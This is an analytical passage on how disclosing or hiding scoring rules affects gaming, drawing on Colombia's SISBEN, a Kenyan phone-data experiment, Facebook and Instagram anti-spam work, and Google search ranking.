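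The Colombian data can't show how families would have behaved if they had received the formula themselves. Officials who control data entry can manipulate a score with almost no effort because they can type whatever they like. A family has to deal with an interviewer who can see the floor and who asks for identity cards and birth certificates. The experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in Kenya comes closer to answering that question, because they disclosed the rule to the people being scored.

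### A secret formula from 2003

The second version of SISBEN had a new questionnaire and a new formula, which the government kept secret. According to Notas de Política, this version dropped income per person, which was easy to falsify, and made the official classification of the family's housing (its "stratum") the most important item. The government also set guidelines for conducting interviews and awarding benefits during election campaigns, built a central database and strengthened its checks on the data.

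After nearly seven years, Notas de Política described the second version as more robust but reported signs that people were manipulating the housing stratum too. It gives no figures for either claim. If the second version was gamed less, secrecy may explain it, but so may the election rules, the central checks or the removal of income.

Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, matched people across two surveys to see who had changed their answers to similar questions. They estimate that about 17% of households with subsidised insurance got it by distorting their answers, and that better-off households gained the most. Camacho and Conover cite an earlier version of the study as evidence of manipulation under the second SISBEN, when the formula was secret. Families evidently didn't need to know the formula's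 weights to cheat, since anyone can guess that a poverty score rewards looking poor. Comparing the 17% with the three million from the first SISBEN doesn't show whether gaming fell, because the 17% covers only households that misreported, while the three million covers changed scores of every kind.

Bottia and colleagues also find that the second version directed the insurance to poor people better than the first. They blame part of the first version's decline on the failure to update it. A new questionnaire can improve targeting by replacing old information, even if people are as willing to cheat as before.

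### Regular replacement and database checks

Notas de Política calls continual renewal the most important protection, because politicians, interviewers, clerks and beneficiaries all learn to get around the controls. A 2001 law called for the third version to be revised within three years. In practice the versions lasted longer. The second arrived in 2003, the third was due in late 2010, and the government designed the fourth in 2016. Suppose officials need a year to learn each version and no old trick works on the next one. By the simple formula in the previous section, gaming would succeed 67% of the time with a new version every three years and 86% with one every seven.

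The third version also removed the general eligibility levels and let each programme set its own cut-off. A family just above one programme's cut-off could still gain from a lower score, but manipulation became less likely to produce a single break in the distribution of scores, which had helped expose gaming of the first version.

By the mid-2010s, the share of people with scores below 50 was rising while poverty measured by surveys was falling, according to *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma. The planning department concluded that the score failed to capture people's ability to earn, so it added a prediction of income to the fourth version. When Karisma asked how the prediction worked, the department refused to explain, arguing that people might falsify their information and that this could threaten the country's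 financial stability.

The department also planned to check answers against at least 34 public and private databases, including tax, pension and credit records. Families now answer under oath, and a false answer can lead to exclusion. These measures make lying riskier whether or not people know the formula. They may also explain why the designers brought back income, which the second version had left out.

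After an early comparison with pension and health records, the department marked 653,000 cases for verification because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. Lopez objects that the government presented this as a victory over cheats when it also reflected poor management of its own databases. A dead person on the register may be an old record that nobody deleted, so the number is not a count of people who gamed the score. Lopez is also concerned that people can't challenge a score whose calculation they aren't allowed to see. Lopez gives no estimate of how much gaming the checks have prevented. The checks probably work best on people with formal jobs, because tax and pension records may show little of what informal workers earn. Lopez cites official figures from 2019 that put 47% in informal work.

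## A randomised test of disclosure in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the results of an experiment in Kenya in which researchers randomly chose which participants would see the formula that scored them. The Colombian case had no comparison group of officials who lacked the formula.

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders offer small loans through phone apps and choose borrowers based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

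They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, from the number of calls to the battery level. Every Wednesday the app offered a new "challenge", which ended the following Tuesday. Participants had to accept it before they could see what it was, so an unattractive challenge couldn't put them off taking part.

In the last weeks of the study, from November 2019 to January 2020, a challenge might offer a participant up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing intelligent, married or skilled with technology. When the rule was hidden, participants learned only the target and the maximum reward. When it was shown, they also got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders for trying different numbers of calls and texts. One formula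 started at 200 shillings, subtracted 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and added 5 for every 10 calls made.

### Measuring manipulation costs

The researchers had spent the previous months measuring how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the rate at random. In a few of these challenges, the app deducted money instead.

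Björkegren and colleagues assume that each further change in a behaviour is harder than the last. In their model, changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½ × c × d², where c is that behaviour's manipulation cost. Someone paid w cents per unit will change it by w/c units. For texts sent, c is 0.035, so a payment of 1 cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. The sender would earn 29 cents for effort worth about 14 cents. For calls made, c is 0.48, so the same payment should produce only two extra calls.

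Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple counts were easier to change than complicated statistics, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

Behaviours that predicted income or intelligence well were not consistently harder to fake than weaker predictors. The phone's average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors and was easy to change. This is only weak evidence against Cofone and Strandburg's expectation that good predictors are usually hard to game, because even the best single behaviour explained less than 2% of the differences between people.

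The highest cost estimates may mean only that few participants thought of an easy way to change the behaviour within a week. Participants hardly changed the average length of their calls, for example, so its estimated cost is enormous. But when the researchers later ran a survey about such incentives, one respondent said he would call a friend and leave the line open all day. Björkegren and colleagues write in the 2020 version of the paper that they tried to reduce this problem by holding focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour, then discussing such methods with participants when they signed up.

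The researchers also used the survey to test whether an operator could skip the experiment and just ask people to guess how hard each behaviour is to change. The guesses of 171 respondents had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. They implied that calls were slightly harder to change than texts, but the experiment found calls about 14 times as hard. According to the researchers' model, a rule based on these guesses would have achieved about 80% of the benefit of using the measured difficulty when predicting income, but none of it when predicting intelligence.

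### A rule that expects gaming

The researchers derived the experiment's standard rule using LASSO, a form of regression that drops less useful features. They trained it on normal behaviour and limited it to three features so that participants could read the rule on a small screen.

The robust rule also has at most three features, but the method for choosing them is different. For each possible set of weights, it works out how everyone in the training data would change their behaviour in response, and calculates the prediction error after those changes. It then picks the weights with the lowest error. For income, the two methods gave these weights, in US cents per call or text:

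| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (c) | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

People with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change, and cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters.

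As in the earlier retraining simulation, the harm comes from differences in gaming ability, which here look like differences in income. With a weight of w, a person changes their behaviour by w/c units and gains w for each, which raises their payment by w²/c. For texts sent, this gain is about 4.5 cents under the standard rule, or 9 cents for someone who finds gaming twice as easy. The robust rule reduces these gains to 0.3 and 0.7 cents. The gain depends on the square of the weight, so a moderate cut in the weight removes most of the distortion.

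Retraining the standard rule could achieve something similar. In simulations based on the measured costs, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse again.

### What participants did with the formula

Björkegren and colleagues compared each group's behaviour during the income challenge with behaviour in weeks without incentives. The table shows the average weekly change, with standard errors in brackets.

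| | Calls made | Texts sent | Texts received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the standard rule rewards | More | Fewer | More |
| Rule hidden | −4.7 (8.3) | +12.5 (13.4) | +17.4 (22.1) |
| Rule shown | +13.7 (12.9) | −17.5 (11.0) | −6.5 (18.8) |

People who saw the rule moved in the rewarded direction on the two behaviours with the largest weights, and people who didn't see it moved the other way. But none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

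Across all the challenges, 75.4% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when the rule was shown, compared with 38.5% when it was hidden. The hidden-rule figure is lower than it would be if people had changed their behaviour at random. Most of the individual estimates are too noisy to rely on.

The income challenge was also a weak test because participants had little to gain. Based on the measured costs, a typical participant who gamed the standard rule perfectly would have added about 5 cents to an average payment of $3.34. Some of the other challenges must have offered more, since the researchers' model predicted much larger errors for the challenges as a whole than for income.

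### The measured cost of transparency

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what each person received with what they would have received if the app had used their true characteristics. For a yes-or-no characteristic, such as above-median intelligence, the right payment was either $10 or nothing. The errors below cover all the challenges together and are root mean squared errors, which count large mistakes more heavily.

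| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal behaviour, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Rule shown, as the model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points and a plausible range of 11% to 34%. Publishing the robust rule would give an error 9.3% higher than keeping the standard rule secret, with a plausible range of about 1% to 17%. The 2020 version of the paper gave the same 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust one.

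These percentages depend on the measure. The researchers had planned to report mean squared error, and by that measure the increases are about 51% and 19%.

Secrecy worked well here. With the standard rule hidden, the error was only about 3% higher than for normal behaviour. Hiding the robust rule also made it more accurate, whereas in the model of Ghalme and colleagues, a firm that prepares for gaming and then hides its rule can do much worse than one that publishes it. The results probably differ because the Kenyan payments rose or fell a little with each call or text, so participants who guessed wrong lost little money, while an applicant who slightly underestimates a lender's threshold gets nothing.

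The model overestimated the standard rule's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that it may not need precise estimates of how much gaming will occur. If so, operators might be able to use it without running months of experiments.

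### How reliable the 23% is

The overall figures are based on more than 1,200 person-weeks (one participant in one week) for each rule and condition. The figures for income alone are based on only 74 to 90. Showing the standard income rule raised its error by 13 cents, or less than 4%, which could easily be chance. The robust rule's 19-cent advantage when both rules were shown could easily be chance too.

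The 23% is probably too high for a typical prediction task because of how the challenges were chosen. Björkegren and colleagues favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed substantially, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming.

One of their robustness checks raises a more serious doubt. It left out participants who had been paid in earlier weeks to change the same behaviours that a rule later used. Without them, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when shown, which reverses the main result. The hidden figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 45 cents. It is also odd, because removing 14% of the person-weeks couldn't raise a simple average that much, so the calculation must give a lot of weight to some small groups. The robust rule still had a lower error than the standard one in this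 check when both were shown ($4.11 against $4.68). The advantage of anticipating gaming therefore looks more secure than the estimate of how much disclosure increases error.

A server failure also forced the researchers to discard a week of data, and mistakes in their calculations made the robust rules they used slightly worse than the best available. They estimate that the median rule still achieved 90% of the possible improvement.

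Some of the rules also predicted poorly even without gaming. Ten measures of phone use explained only 2.6% of the variation in income. Paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1% larger than a rule using all ten, so even slight gaming could make such a rule worse than ignoring the phone data. A real lender with years of repayment records might have a more accurate rule, and so more to lose if borrowers learned it.

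### What a week-long challenge leaves out

Participants who received the formula could use it immediately, so any gaming appeared within a week. The experiment can't show how long the others would have needed to work out the rule, because they had only a week and didn't learn their payment until the end. A borrower who applies to the same lender every month has more chances to learn the rule.

The researchers also made sure that nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later received a hidden challenge for the same one. This kept people's own knowledge of the rule out of the hidden condition, so the comparison measures the effect of knowing it. But participants could still have told each other what they had seen. If many did, the hidden group knew more than it should have, and the experiment underestimates the effect of disclosure.

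Real lenders face people who are far more determined than the experiment's participants. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithms and took $30,000 in a day. The lender's secrecy may have delayed him for those months. But he could collect answers from 30 apparent customers at once, while each participant in the experiment got one answer a week.

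## Facebook's filters against spam and phishing

Spammers and phishers on a social network resemble the fraudster with 30 SIM cards more than the participants in Nairobi. Stein and colleagues describe the attackers Facebook faced in 2011 as well funded, with skilled full-time staff, stolen accounts and networks of infected computers around the world. Facebook's system ran 25 billion checks a day on what users read and wrote. Anyone who sends thousands of messages through those checks can learn what they block by seeing which messages get through.

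### The attack-and-defence cycle

In one early campaign, phishers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends. Facebook could easily recognise the wording and the volume. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and sent it through more channels. Facebook responded by checking users' spam reports, signs of disguised text and the IP addresses the messages came from. The phishers then needed proxies and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to continue. Stein and colleagues say this attack was destroyed but similar ones happen all the time.

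Each round of such a contest follows their four-phase cycle.

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it | How Facebook tries to change its length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | The attack runs and Facebook hasn't noticed | Attacker | Shorten it with user reports and searches for unusual activity |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten it by training and installing classifiers faster |
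| Defence | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Defender | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round | Defender | Lengthen it by using features that are expensive to change |

The attacker does all the work in the mutate phase, but the defender controls it because the attack earns nothing during that phase. The defender's aim is to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose a spam campaign runs for 10 hours before Facebook stops it, and the spammer then needs 40 hours to notice and find a new version, so spam gets through 20% of the time. Either halving the 10 hours or doubling the 40 would reduce that to 11%, and doing both would reduce it to 6%.

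### Speed before accuracy

Phishing can spread from friend to friend, so the early hours matter more than those percentages show. Stein and colleagues plot one attack that began with a small set of accounts. The attackers took over the accounts of users who typed their passwords into a fake page, then used those accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours, the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in hour 8, blocked it and began returning the stolen accounts, and the volume fell. If an attack like this doubled every hour, detecting it an hour earlier would halve its size.

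Stein and colleagues would therefore rather deploy a worse classifier now than wait for a better one. They compare a filter with a 2% false-positive rate, used while an attack affects 1,000 users, with one that has a 1% rate but arrives a day later, when the attack affects 100,000. Applied to those users, the rates mean 20 mistakes today or 1,000 tomorrow. Waiting also exposes another 99,000 people to the attack and lets the training data go out of date.

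The example assumes that the number of mistakes grows with the size of the attack. But a filter that checks everybody's messages can make mistakes on any of them, however small the attack is. If it wrongly blocked 2% of ordinary messages, it would block 200,000 out of ten million. The argument is convincing for a filter aimed at one attack, but much less so for a general filter.

To respond to attacks faster, Facebook introduced a system that let engineers load new features and retrained classifiers while everything kept running. Previously, they had to write, review and test new code, then install it on thousands of machines. Simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, updated within 15 milliseconds, but counting how many different users had posted a link took up to a day. Stein and colleagues expect attackers to find the slower, more complicated features harder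 to adapt to, so a feature that takes attackers longer to get around may update too late to help Facebook detect an attack sooner.

Facebook could also act after delivering a message. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011) describes how Facebook routed links through its own servers so that it could warn users or block a malicious site when somebody clicked.

### Features that are expensive to change

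One of Stein's slides, about a phishing campaign that used many web addresses, reads "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" An attacker can reword a message for free, but needs access to another computer to send it from a new IP address. A classifier that uses IP addresses may therefore remain useful for longer than one that relies on wording, even if it is slightly less accurate.

The advantage shrinks once attackers have acquired the means to evade a filter. Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers relied heavily on IP addresses and the distance between successive logins, and attackers responded by logging in through proxies and botnets. IP addresses didn't help against malware, because it sends messages from the victim's own computer. Spam reports from the victim's friends worked best against malware. Attackers can try to game those reports too, so Facebook took account of each reporter's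 reputation and limited the rate of reports.

Stein and colleagues give no figures for these costs. Björkegren and colleagues later ran an experiment to estimate such costs for phone use, but for Facebook, black-market prices offer a rough substitute. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of 4 cents each. Some of these sellers also advertised Facebook accounts, at about 10 cents without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 with it. Requiring a working phone number seems to have made a fake account at least four times as expensive, although the researchers couldn't test the Facebook accounts and some of the offers may have been scams.

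IP addresses had become much less of an obstacle by then. Sellers had registered 79% of the Twitter accounts from unique addresses around the world and could still sell them for a few cents each. Account age was a weak obstacle too. Twitter required stronger evidence before disabling an older account, so sellers created accounts months in advance and advertised them as "pre-aged".

### Recovery in the market for fake accounts

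Thomas and colleagues used their purchases to build a classifier for accounts the sellers had registered. It used patterns in names and email addresses, and signs of automation such as a registration form completed within a second. When they applied it to a year of Twitter registrations, it flagged several million accounts. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of all the accounts the 27 sellers had created.

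The researchers immediately placed 16 orders with the ten sellers they suspected of having the largest stocks. The purge had already made 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received useless, and one seller told them that everybody's stock had gone. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879 accounts, of which 54% were useless. Prices had not risen appreciably.

The fortnight is not a reliable measure of the time needed to beat the classifier. Twitter had used the classifier to remove existing accounts but was still working with the researchers to build it into the registration process, so sellers may have been able to restock using their old methods. If the classifier had been checking new registrations, sellers would also have had to find out what gave them away, and recovery would probably have taken longer.

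Before the purge, some sellers hardly changed their methods. Two purchases from one seller were enough to recognise its accounts accurately for the rest of the study. Several others changed their patterns at about the same time, around October and again around January, possibly because they used the same software and it had been updated. Thomas and colleagues attribute the stable prices and supply to how little pressure the sellers were under. The classifier kept working for months partly because nobody had yet used it against the sellers.

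### Hidden and delayed responses

Facebook tries to stop phishing without alerting the attacker by showing suspected messages only to their sender. Stein and colleagues describe this design but don't report how long attackers took to notice it, or compare it with a system whose criteria or responses were open. They say they believe it helped make Facebook the safest place on the internet. The system could withhold responses from a small group of users to check a classifier's accuracy, so a similar experiment on hidden responses might have been feasible.

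DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, ran an experiment of this sort on Instagram, which Facebook owned. They studied five services that sold likes and followers. Customers gave the services their passwords. Some services used each customer's account to follow strangers, hoping the strangers would follow back. Others made their customers' accounts like and follow one another.

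The researchers set daily limits on activity from the networks the services used. Where a network also carried ordinary users, they set the limit so that 99% of those users stayed below it. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram blocked follows above the limit for one tenth of accounts. For another tenth, it allowed those follows but removed them a day later. A third group served as a control.

The services reacted to blocking immediately. They cut their follows to below the limit and kept testing it, apparently automatically. Keeping the limit secret helped little because every blocked follow revealed it. The services did not react to the delayed removals. The researchers then extended the treatment to 90% of accounts, with delayed removal for about a week and then blocking. Again the services ignored the removals and cut back only when the blocking started.

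Over the following months, Instagram continued to block excess likes and to remove follows after a delay. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks, which the filter didn't cover. But two related services moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was still removing them.

This is good evidence that delay can keep a classifier useful, but the services may have had little reason to care about delayed removals. A stranger could follow back before Instagram removed the original follow, and some services offered to unfollow people automatically anyway. Another service, Hublaagram, earned most of its money from likes, which Instagram couldn't remove after a delay. Hublaagram took three weeks to react when Instagram blocked likes, and a few months later it stopped accepting payments because it couldn't reliably deliver likes. Blocking revealed the limit, but it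 also did more visible damage to a service's business than delayed removal did.

Makers of online games use delay similarly when they ban cheaters in waves, waiting weeks or longer before closing all the accounts that use a cheating program. The Instagram experiment supports this practice only indirectly, because the program's customers notice a ban and a wave therefore only postpones its author's reaction, whereas the Instagram services apparently never reacted to the removals.

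### Adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Facebook's parent company, Meta, still describes attackers changing whatever is easiest to change. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), it had enrolled nearly 500,000 public figures in a facial recognition programme to catch scam adverts that impersonate them. The August edition of the *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that Meta's detection systems contributed to a fall of over 80% in user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities. Instead, scammers increasingly posed as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whom victims find harder to check. The March edition of the *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described a romance-scam network that similarly switched from military to medical personas. The 80% fall therefore measures the decline of one exploit, and total fraud may have fallen much less.

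Domains are also still cheap. Scammers who impersonated convenience stores in Taiwan registered slightly altered web addresses as quickly as defenders blocked the old ones. Meta responded by checking newly registered domains for names resembling the brands, and blocked more than 10,000, some before the scammers had used them on its platforms. This approach is meant to prevent the attack phase of the cycle.

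Some operators work around rules that Meta publishes. One network promoting Russian interests in France and Africa avoided the restrictions on political advertising by paying for patriotic adverts that didn't count as political. Once it had built up an audience, it showed them political posts without paying to promote them. The network's Pages had about 184,000 followers when Meta removed them. Publishing the policy presumably made this easier to plan, though an advertiser could also have learned what counted as political by submitting adverts and seeing which Meta rejected.

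Knowledge of how to evade the filters is also for sale. Meta sent legal letters to eight marketing consultants who advertised that they could get round its enforcement. Such consultants could help exploits spread faster, because their customers don't have to discover the exploits themselves.

Meta's reports provide little basis for measuring recovery times. Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, suddenly stopped in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same tactics, aimed at Hungary. Meta doesn't explain the break, so it can't be counted as time spent recovering from a patch. Meta also says its behaviour-based methods remain effective against attackers who use AI, but the evidence it cites is the networks it caught, which leaves out those that escaped detection.

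The stockpiling that Thomas and colleagues found on Twitter also happens on Facebook. Meta disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created predominantly in Pakistan, that it believes somebody was storing for later use in scams. Because the accounts did almost nothing, classifiers had little behaviour to examine. One clue was their Hindi names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants. Meta printed an example in its report, and the operators could easily fix that mistake by using a list of real names. Meta also mentions other clues from when the accounts were registered, but doesn't say what they were.

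## Google's search ranking

The Instagram services learned a secret limit from the follows that Instagram blocked. Website owners get more feedback from Google, because they can search for any phrase at any time and see where their pages rank and which pages rank above them. Google keeps its ranking formula secret and has been changing it for more than 25 years.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of making websites rank higher in search results. Some of it is useful, such as making pages load faster, and some is gaming. Honest sites have more reason to optimise for rankings than honest email senders have to optimise for spam filters, because a filter can deliver every legitimate message but only one page can come first for "best headphones". *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form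 of SEO.

### How links became a target

Google's founders published their original ranking method, PageRank, in 1998. It treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if it comes from an important page. To calculate a page's score, take every page that links to it, divide that page's score by the number of links on it, and add up the results. The score is then

b + 0.85 × (that sum),

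where b is the small score of a page that nobody links to.

Links were a good proxy for quality while people linked mainly to pages they found useful, but web pages are easy to make. Suppose somebody creates 100 worthless pages, each with a single link to a shop. Each page has a score of b, so the shop's score rises from b to b + 0.85 × 100b, or 86b. If the shop links back to all 100 pages and nowhere else, they return part of its score, which rises to about 310b.

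People also bought links, swapped them and posted them in comments. Google's current spam policies give the example of a forum post that thanks the other posters and ends with a link reading "best pizza san diego". Google permits paid links if the site marks them in the page's code so that they don't count towards ranking. *GEOHunter* (2026) lists earlier research on link-spam networks and private blog networks, which are groups of sites that someone runs to link to another site.

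Google responded with two well-known updates. Panda, in February 2011, lowered the ranking of sites full of thin or copied content, and Google said it noticeably affected about 12% of US searches. Penguin, in April 2012, lowered sites with manufactured links and affected about 3% of searches in English. These percentages measure the share of searches affected, not how much gaming fell.

Penguin also created a new exploit. If bad links could lower a site's ranking, a business could buy some for a competitor. Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links later that year, but it ran Penguin only occasionally. A site that cleaned up its links just after the October 2014 run had to wait almost two years for the next one. In September 2016, Google made Penguin run continuously and began to discount spam links instead of demoting the whole site. Discounting removes the benefit of buying links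 without giving anyone a reason to aim them at a rival. It is also less visible than a demotion, so a customer may keep paying for links that do nothing.

### Inferring the hidden criteria

Google publishes a lot of advice about what it wants to rank highly, including the manual for the people it pays to rate search results. It uses their ratings to test changes to its ranking formula, but the ratings don't directly change any site's ranking. The manual describes the quality Google wants but omits most of the measurements its formula uses to estimate that quality. A site owner who follows the manual may therefore improve the site rather than game the formula.

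Patents contain more detail about methods, but companies patent many things they never use. One that Google obtained in 2012 describes a system for preventing this kind of inference. It responds to suspected manipulation by changing a page's rank slowly, at random or in the wrong direction at first, then monitors the owner's response. Court evidence is more reliable. At the US government's antitrust trial in October 2023, the Google executive Pandu Nayak testified about Navboost, which uses about 13 months of users' clicks to adjust rankings.

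SEO companies still learn about Google's formula mainly from the rankings. They change a page, then see whether its ranking changes. The results are noisy because competitors are also changing their pages and Google is changing the formula. Companies partly overcome this noise by tracking huge numbers of searches automatically, although Google's spam policies forbid scraping results to check rankings.

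Google may also have begun to falsify this feedback. *User First Intelligence* (2026) relays trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered results to suspected rank trackers, with social media and forum sites in place of the sites they were tracking. One tracker found this on 8% of its pages. Ahrefs, an SEO company, put the figure at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider.

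If Google altered pages independently at random, trackers could mostly get around it by repeating their checks and going by the majority, as Lowd and Meek pointed out for spam filters that sometimes give wrong answers. Even with 20% of pages altered, three or more of five checks would be false only about 6% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if Google recognises a tracker and shows it the same false page every time.

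### The 2024 leak

In May 2024, Rand Fishkin of the marketing company SparkToro received an email from someone who claimed to have internal documentation from Google's search division. The files had been public on GitHub since 27 March, but they attracted wide attention in the SEO industry only in late May, when Fishkin and another specialist, Mike King, wrote about them. As with the rules on SpamAssassin's website, the information was public for some time before it reached many of the people who might use it.

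According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, the leak covered more than 2,500 modules and 14,000 attributes, which are pieces of data that Google may use in ranking. It didn't include the attributes' weights. Search Engine Roundtable collected reactions from SEO specialists, who noticed "siteAuthority" and Navboost among the features and complained that Google had denied using many of them. However, a feature's presence in the documents doesn't prove that Google uses it to rank pages. Search Engine Journal reported early doubts about whether the files came from Google Search. Google later confirmed that they were authentic but said some might be outdated or incomplete.

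The leak disclosed a list of features without their weights, which is roughly what Cofone and Strandburg recommend that lenders publish. Such a list probably matters more in search than in lending, because an SEO company can use it to decide what to test and can run those tests on thousands of pages. X, by contrast, publishes the complete scoring rule for Community Notes.

It's difficult to say whether the leak increased gaming. The first reports came too early to show a change, and Bevendorff and colleagues had stopped collecting data eight months before the leak. A simple before-and-after comparison would also be unreliable, because Google finished a major ranking update in April 2024 and began showing AI-generated summaries to US users in May.

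### A year of product-review searches

Bevendorff and colleagues studied product reviews because the incentives to game them are strong. Many review sites earn a commission when a reader clicks an affiliate link and buys something, so they profit from a high ranking whether or not they have tested the product.

The researchers made a list of 7,392 searches beginning with "best", such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this once in August 2022, then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies a simple formula to ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular web pages.

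| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 4 of 45 |
| Bing | 42% | 14 of 62 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 19 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 1 of 30 |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | Not assessed |

DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the two don't count as separate evidence. The last row is an unfair comparison because most pages in the collection have nothing to do with product reviews. ChatNoir is a better comparison, although it found fewer reviews of any kind.

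ChatNoir ranks pages with BM25, a formula that has been public for decades, yet it returned less spam than the commercial engines, which keep their formulas secret. One likely reason is that nobody earns money by ranking highly on a research engine like ChatNoir, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy.

Across many thousands of pages, those nearer the top of the commercial results had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. This doesn't mean that adding affiliate links would raise a page's rank. Affiliate links aren't proof of spam either, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a site was spam, a low-quality review farm or a magazine.

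### How long the updates worked

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of an update. Some came back later, but most of the review spam sites the researchers identified were defunct by the end of the study. A typical one first looked like a legitimate review site, then switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products. Sellers of fake Twitter accounts similarly let the accounts age before use.

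The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages in Google's results fell sharply after September 2022, then again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effects mostly short-lived but don't estimate how long a recovery took. The three updates that Google aimed at product reviews during the study were about 22 and 7 weeks apart, so the recoveries probably took weeks or months. The timing of the first and largest fall is especially uncertain because the researchers have no data from the nine weeks between their first and second collections, when Google released four updates.

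Without a comparison group, it's also hard to tell how much of each fall the update caused. Between February and August 2023, the same measure for Bing fell by almost 70%, although Bing says less about its updates than Google does. Bevendorff and colleagues can't tell whether Bing was cracking down on spam or Google's updates had driven some spammers out of business.

Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Google also favoured affiliate pages less in the last two collections, when a page had on average 0.07 more affiliate links for each place nearer the top, down from about 0.2 earlier. But the text in all the search engines' results became more repetitive, so Google may have reduced one kind of gaming without improving the quality of what people read.

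The headline of 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* overstates the evidence. A Google spokesperson responded that the study covered only product reviews, and that it found Google improving and doing better than its competitors. Both points are fair, but the study also found that the gains from individual updates tended to fade.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covered a much wider range of searches. Google completed three general ranking updates and two spam updates during the study, and the average quality of the websites in the results hardly changed. However, a large improvement in the few subjects that attract the most spam could easily have little effect on an average over so many searches.

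### Spam policies in 2025 and 2026

Google released one spam update in 2025, in August, and several in 2026, including updates in June, August and September. It announces when these updates happen and describes them in general terms as improvements to its automated systems, such as SpamBrain, which uses AI to detect spam. Google says a site that makes changes may rank better once these systems have learned, over a period of months, that the site complies with Google's policies. The delay makes it harder for spammers to learn which change helped, but honest sites demoted by mistake face the same wait.

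Google publishes detailed policies, with examples of what it will and won't punish. Its site reputation policy covers a practice known as parasite SEO. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its website, so a casino promoter can pay to place reviews on a respected medical site and benefit from its reputation. Google lists the factors its reviewers consider, such as whether the page's design matches the rest of the site and whether the same text appears elsewhere. It says no single factor is necessary or sufficient, which makes the list less useful to anyone trying to do just enough to pass.

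Publishers complained that the policy punished legitimate commercial partnerships, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. According to Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%*, Google agreed to stop applying these manual demotions in results shown to users in the European Economic Area from 30 August 2026. The change depends on the searcher's location, so a French newspaper can still be demoted in results shown to Americans.

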